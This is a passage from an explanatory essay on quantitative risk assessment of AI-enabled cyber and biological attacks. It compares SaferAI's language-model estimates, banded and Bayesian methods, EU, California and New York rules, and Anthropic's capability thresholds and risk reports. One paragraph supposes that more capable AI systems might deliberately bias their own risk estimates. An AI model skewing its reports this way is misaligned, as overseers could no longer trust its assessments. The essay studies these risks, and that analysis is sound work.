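The language model also made errors that people would be less likely to make. It sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI, although the prompt defined this AI as also able to do all the easier tasks. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. One of the written reasons was that unreliable tools can get in an attacker's way. But part of the reduction was an artefact, because the language model had replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. If a quantity is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, replacing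 it with a narrow range around 10 cuts its average from 37 to about 10, even if the attack is unchanged.

Jackson and colleagues also raise a problem of circularity in their workshop paper. An AI developer's own product may be an unreliable judge of the danger such products pose, and more capable systems might deliberately bias their answers. In SaferAI's study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates and its own Cybench score set the level for the best AI of the time, so the model was in effect estimating how useful it would be to criminals.

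SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures at this stage and presents them as a starting point for criticism. The comparison between human and simulated experts supports this advice, since changing who supplies the estimates can alter the result more than moving from one generation of AI to the next.

### Testing the models against events

Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the recorded damage hardly changes, analysts know that they should review the model. The AI-assisted cyber attacks of 2026 could be a first test of SaferAI's nine models. Jackson and colleagues discuss these models and the problem of validation at length, but mention no comparison with the attacks recorded that year.

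Such a comparison would be difficult because victims often keep attacks secret and estimates of damage differ widely between sources. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped anyone find or exploit them. As more attackers use AI, it also becomes harder to know what would have happened without it. Jackson and colleagues think that trials may eventually be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

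SaferAI's assumptions would complicate the test further. In its models, every attacker in a scenario has full use of the AI, without safeguards, and defenders haven't improved. If damage rose by 50% when the model had predicted a doubling, the model might be wrong, or half of the attackers might not have adopted AI yet. A fair test would need a separate estimate of how many attackers had adopted it.

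Analysts can test parts of a model more easily than the whole. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's assumptions with the results of randomised trials, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues allows a rough comparison for Righetti's model. The 95% interval for the difference between the trial's two groups in completing the core tasks runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of Righetti's 10-point threshold, although the trial's tasks and participants were not the ones Righetti specified. The trial did not test Righetti's estimates of attempts or escalation, and AI models have improved since.

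### Bands or a network

Two other proposals differ over how precise an assessment of AI should try to be. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI in 2025. Their assessors begin with a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, and the tools and access people have given it. They trace how each could lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to the features that would make them possible. For each path, they estimate:

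P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors answer in bands that each span a factor of ten, and a ten-level matrix combines likelihood with severity. Suppose an AI system can certainly write convincing fraudulent emails, the chance that criminals will use it to do so is between 10% and 100%, and the chance that this use would lead to losses above $100 million is between 1% and 10%. The overall chance is then between 0.1% and 10%. This range is wide, but the assessors needed only a rough judgement at each stage.

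In early 2026, Jackson and several coauthors proposed a Bayesian network for calculating whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a risk threshold at which a company or government has promised to act. Analysts can update such a network when they learn something new.

In the fraud example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is highly skilled at deception. The chance of losses above $100 million is 30% if it is and 5% if it isn't, or 10% overall. Now suppose the AI passes a test that 90% of highly skilled systems and 20% of others pass. The chance that it is highly skilled rises to 53%, and the chance of the losses to 18%. If the banks then introduce a new check that reduces the 30% to 12% and the 5% to 2%, the overall chance falls to 7%. If the threshold for action is 15%, the test result would require action, and the new check would remove the need for it.

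An assessor using bands that each cover a factor of ten could put 10% and 18% in the same band and miss the effect of the test. But the network needed a separate probability for every combination of circumstances, and its apparent precision depends on all of them. If experts' estimates of the 30% figure differ by a factor of ten, whether the result is above 15% depends mostly on whose estimate is used, and a band would more fairly represent what they know.

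The methods also suit different stages of an assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues' procedure searches broadly for ways a system could cause harm, while a network examines one threat in detail. Murray and colleagues consider the search systematic but warn that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so it can represent how banks respond to fraud or how criminals respond to the banks, but not both at once.

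The workshop paper treats the SaferAI method and the network as complementary. All three proposals' lead authors co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent comparison.

### Dependence and coverage

All of these models must account for the dependence between the steps of an attack. Righetti did this by judgement. The evidence suggested that about 20% of people without doctorates would get past the practical obstacles, and Righetti raised this to 50% for those who had already succeeded in the laboratory. This is better than ignoring the dependence, but one reviewer wrote that the two kinds of success were "too intertwined" to estimate separately.

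SaferAI's model accounts for more of the dependence between steps. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the attacker has completed the previous one, and a higher benchmark score can raise the probability of several steps at once. Each simulation run takes all its values from a single expert, so a run can reflect one expert's expectation of large AI effects at every step. Mixing different experts' estimates at random within a run would miss some of the most extreme results.

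None of these models fully accounts for the link between ability and motivation. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of people with bachelor's degrees, to about 10%, estimated yearly deaths stayed below 10,000. When he raised only their willingness to attack, to one attempt per million people a year, deaths stayed below 33,000. Making both changes raised deaths above 100,000. If easier attacks also attract more attackers, a model that treats ability and motivation as independent could greatly underestimate the risk.

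The models also leave out most ways people could misuse AI. SaferAI selected nine combinations of attacker, target and method, and Righetti studied one kind of biological attack. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants regarded many current estimates as lower bounds for this reason. Including the missing scenarios could raise the total risk but not lower it. However, the estimate for any single scenario can be too high, so the sum is a lower bound only if the individual estimates are about right.

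A lower bound on risk may be enough to show that a safeguard is worth its cost, but it can't show that a system is safe to release, because the largest risk may be one that nobody modelled. Jackson and colleagues note that there is no objective rule for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have detailed lists of attackers' methods.

Any model will go out of date. Workshop participants generally favoured revising a model when its assumptions change, for instance after the release of a much more capable AI, and not only at fixed intervals. They suggested recording each assumption with the evidence for it. Many doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

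### Do numbers help experts find where they disagree?

SaferAI argues that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which qualitative assessments alone can't do. Righetti's review allows a small test of this claim. Righetti assumed that AI would make people without doctorates twice as likely to attempt an attack. Three reviewers considered assuming an increase but decided against it, and one called it "too speculative". Removing the increase from Righetti's calculation, with everything else unchanged, lowers the estimated yearly chance from 1.4% to 0.8%. A qualitative exchange could have revealed the disagreement, but not that it accounted for over 40% of the estimated risk.

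The comparison between human and simulated experts was also useful because it showed where better data would improve the estimates. Both groups gave similar probabilities for the steps of an attack, so most of the gap in total damage had to come from their estimates of the number of attackers and the damage they do.

But part of this benefit comes from dividing the problem into steps, which qualitative assessors can also do. The National Academies committee did so in 2018 when it rated viruses and bacteria separately. Two experts who rate the same step "easy" and "nearly impossible" can see where they disagree without numbers. They need numbers when they use the same word to mean different things, or when they want to know which of several disagreements matters most.

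Survey estimates can also differ because respondents interpret a question differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, answers about whether a known virus could cause an epidemic fell into two clusters. The written explanations showed that some respondents had counted viruses to which most people are now immune, and that others were unsure whether to allow for public health measures. Part of the gap therefore came from how respondents read the question rather than from disagreement about biology, and the percentages alone would not have shown this.

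Some disputes concern the model itself. Five of Righetti's reviewers doubted that success outside the laboratory was a useful parameter to estimate. The form required a number, but they could not express this objection by entering one.

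## What companies and lawmakers require of risk assessments

The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules that make the largest AI companies consider how their models could contribute to a catastrophe. None requires a calculation like Righetti's or SaferAI's. The companies' own policies also state most of their conclusions in words, though they now include numbers in the definitions of a few of those words.

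### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. Companies can show they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every company that signs it to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, manipulation of many people, and loss of human control over a model.

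For each risk, the company writes scenarios, collects evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and then estimates its probability and severity. The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The chapter's three examples are a single word such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a matrix with ranges of percentages and euros. A company can therefore use the second format without defining "unlikely".

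The Code also requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research and beyond best practice. A one-word score such as "moderate" is hard to reconcile with this requirement, because an official could argue that it stopped being good enough once researchers had published numerical models. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, so its drafters probably knew how little agreement there was.

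The estimate may not affect the decision. Under the Code, a company must divide each of the four risks into tiers defined by what a model can do, and can choose whether to add risk estimates to the definitions. It then applies a safety margin that allows for weak tests, failing safeguards and the past accuracy of similar assessments, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. Officials can use the samples to check how the company interpreted its results, whichever form the estimate takes.

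The Code also commits companies to forecasting dangerous capabilities, which is an old proposal. Each company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must explain its assumptions and may use joint forecasts with other companies. These forecasts are much easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe, because the company will usually know within a few years whether they were right.

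The measure doesn't require anyone to score the forecasts, and a range as wide as "2027 to 2032" is hard to get wrong. Scoring them would be worthwhile. If companies gave each of several tiers a 10% chance of being reached within a year, and then reached half of them, the AI Office would have a good reason to demand wider safety margins.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for harm but describes likelihood in words, as a "foreseeable and material risk". According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the law covers risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures for harm. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual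 revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026.

The law's figures for harm determine which scenarios count. An attack that seriously injures 60 people is covered, but ten separate attacks that each destroy $50 million of property are not. The figures don't specify how likely a scenario must be to count as a material risk. If two companies both put the yearly chance of an attack with 60 deaths at 1 in 10,000, one could call the risk material and the other immaterial without either contradicting the law's figures. The NRC, by contrast, sets a numerical limit on frequency for nuclear plants, of one large release per million reactor-years.

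Companies may also define catastrophe differently from the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and addresses SB 53 in a separate document. The policy's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A "low" rating under the policy therefore doesn't mean that an attack that kills 60 people is unlikely.

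### Capability or risk

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyber attacks in the frameworks of three companies.

| Company and version | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against "reasonably hardened targets" | Capability |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Finds and exploits serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Capability |
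| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives "sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | |

A model that automated attacks on well-defended companies could reach OpenAI's "High" without reaching DeepMind's threshold, because the added harm might never become severe if the companies noticed most of the attacks early. DeepMind's wording is the closest of the three to a risk threshold, since an analyst can calculate expected harm. But DeepMind gives no figures for "sufficient" and "severe", so two analysts with the same calculation could still disagree about whether a model reaches the threshold.

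DeepMind also sets a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, so small increases from one model to the next can't add up unnoticed. OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no baseline, although the company considers added risk elsewhere in its framework.

Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned cyber attacks but called the exact threshold "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped cyber attacks without settling the threshold. Two months later Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, though the policy didn't require this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it odd that the company's August assessment still left cyber attacks out of its main threats.

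Anthropic has two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In the footnotes to CB-2, the attackers are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, the rare experts number in the hundreds, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI of 2023.

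The policy does not put a number on "significantly", so readers cannot tell whether the 1.42-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated would be enough. Once a model's capabilities cross a threshold and trigger precautions, someone has to judge the remaining risk. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which uses the same word again.

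### How Anthropic reaches a conclusion

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has published Risk Reports, which the policy now requires every three to six months. Anthropic's own specialists draft each report, which describes the threats, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify that risk. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

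Paté-Cornell wants a risk analysis to be independent of the decision maker's preferences, but under Anthropic's policy the same two people approve both the analysis and the decision. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's contribution small. The trust can also request an outside review, but the policy requires one only if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

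Anthropic (2026) introduced the reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but their headline conclusions are adjectives rather than numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues harmful goals of its own) from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell that the estimate rose, but not by how much.

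The assessment of weapons is even looser. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post explaining the 186-page August report, describes the report's section on weapons as less formal than the one on misalignment. In an earlier Risk Report, Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk from novel weapons fit on a single page.

The reports have nevertheless revealed facts that outsiders could not have known. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anyone calculating the risk during that period would have assumed that the filters covered all traffic, so the result would have been wrong however carefully they chose the other inputs.

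### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, but it has weaker safeguards and is open only to organisations Anthropic has approved (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

Anthropic had reached the same conclusion twice before in 2026, with reservations. In June it called the decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The company had reworded CB-2 in late May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. The change makes the later judgements harder to compare with the earlier ones,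 though the new wording may well describe the danger better.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence for November's decision. Each participant used the model for up to 16 hours on a project about either rare-earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria.

| Result | Bacterial viruses | Rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who said they couldn't have finished in time without the model | 13 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

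Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. By that estimate, people using the model did 120 hours of work in 16 hours, assuming eight-hour days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were and cited barely relevant research.

The participants' own opinions are the weakest part of this evidence, because such opinions were a poor guide to the measured results in Hong and colleagues' trial. The feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion and are better evidence, because someone other than the participants gave them.

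Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but not with how Anthropic reached it. He describes such decisions as "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers data, sees the numbers rise a little and decides whether they have risen enough. He asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance, because someone could find a way around the model's remaining weaknesses after its release.

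Anthropic could easily meet his first complaint by publishing, before it runs the tests, the result that would change its mind. It says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a fair reason to let the tests change over time, but not to leave the passing score open once Anthropic has chosen a test. The second complaint is harder to meet, because no test before release can cover methods people invent afterwards. More frequent testing would help, but *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the judgement on that model depended heavily on tests involving people, which are slow to repeat.

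### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a firmer basis for capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much added risk is too much, then use a risk model to find the level of ability at which an AI would add that much, and set the capability threshold there. For each new model, the company would mainly test abilities, because the researchers consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on directly.

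Suppose criminals attempt one kind of online fraud 500,000 times a year. If 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, the yearly damage is $500 million. A company decides that its model may add no more than $100 million to that. If nothing else changes, the success rate can rise to 2.4%. The company then needs to find the test score at which an AI would raise the success rate that far.

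Even a test that reproduced the fraud perfectly would be poor at detecting such a small difference. Researchers would need about 21,000 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 2.4% from 2%. The company also has to assume that the number of attempts stays the same. If AI enabled criminals to make 20% more attempts, the increase alone would use up the whole $100 million.

Anterola and colleagues applied the approach to real cyber attacks, again multiplying attempts, success rate and harm. Their first difficulty was setting a baseline for worldwide damage. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. If the limit were $1 billion of added damage a year, AI could increase the total by 0.2% on the central estimate, 1% at the low end of the interval and 6% on the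 FBI's figure.

They also multiply the added harm by a factor for how the company releases the model, with public access through the company's servers set at 1. Suppose a model released that way would add $2 billion in harm a year. If the factor is 0.2 for a restricted release and 3 for downloadable weights, the added harm would be $0.4 billion for the restricted release and $6 billion for the downloadable weights. Only the restricted release would stay within the $1 billion limit, so a single capability threshold can't serve for all three forms of release.

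These factors are invented, and Anterola and colleagues chose most of the values in their paper as illustrations. Their model also neglects correlations between the stages of an attack. They found too little evidence on biological weapons to derive any threshold. The method therefore helps least with the decision that Anthropic found hardest in 2026, though it does list what researchers would need to measure.

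### The case for numerical limits and the case against

Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. If each company defines "significant" for itself, a company with a lax definition can release models sooner while appearing to keep the same promises, and its competitors come under pressure to do the same. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

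Anthropic has tried numerical limits. The first version of its policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before further growth made a model dangerous. After a year, Anthropic admitted that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and changed the policy. Because the buffer was a number, the company could see that it had fallen short, which would have been much harder if the policy had only required "an adequate margin".

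Anthropic's policy still has a numerical threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross it if the rate of AI progress doubles from what it was before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better methods bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain, or two years' growth in one. The company clarified this in April 2026 because some readers of version 3.0 had thought "doubling" might refer to researchers' productivity.

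In November Mowshowitz objected to the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold either, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and perhaps threefold. The estimate didn't settle the argument, because METR may not have measured quite what the policy describes and the estimate's range includes the limit. Still, both sides knew what they were arguing about, whereas on biology Mowshowitz could only ask what would count as crossing the threshold.

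Companies can also adjust a calculation until the result is within the limit. Righetti's report gives three values for one parameter, and with a limit of 1.5% a year, two would pass and the third would fail. A company could probably defend choosing either of the two that pass. Adjectives are even easier to adjust, because a company can change "moderate" to "low" without changing any input. A calculation has the advantage that an auditor who sees it can find the parameter and ask about it. This advantage disappears if the company publishes only the result, and then a precise figure may well be worse than a word, because people will trust it more.

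Limits on test results seem more useful for now than limits on the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic could set a limit in advance, as Gupta and colleagues did for "material" uplift, and treat CB-2 as crossed if, for example, two teams score 5 out of 10 for feasibility. The limit would be crude, and a company could choose an easy test, but outside experts could argue about the limit and the test before anyone knew the result.

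Freese (2026), in *The Threshold Problem*, raises a different objection, which better data would not remove. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that person may have billions invested in going ahead while other people would suffer the harm. Numbers can make this political choice look like engineering. The objection applies just as much to "low but acceptable", where the choice is harder to see. It is mainly about who should set the limit, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also think that regulators are better placed to do so than companies. The NRC set the limits that nuclear plant owners have to meet, whereas the EU's Code leaves each company to write and justify its own.
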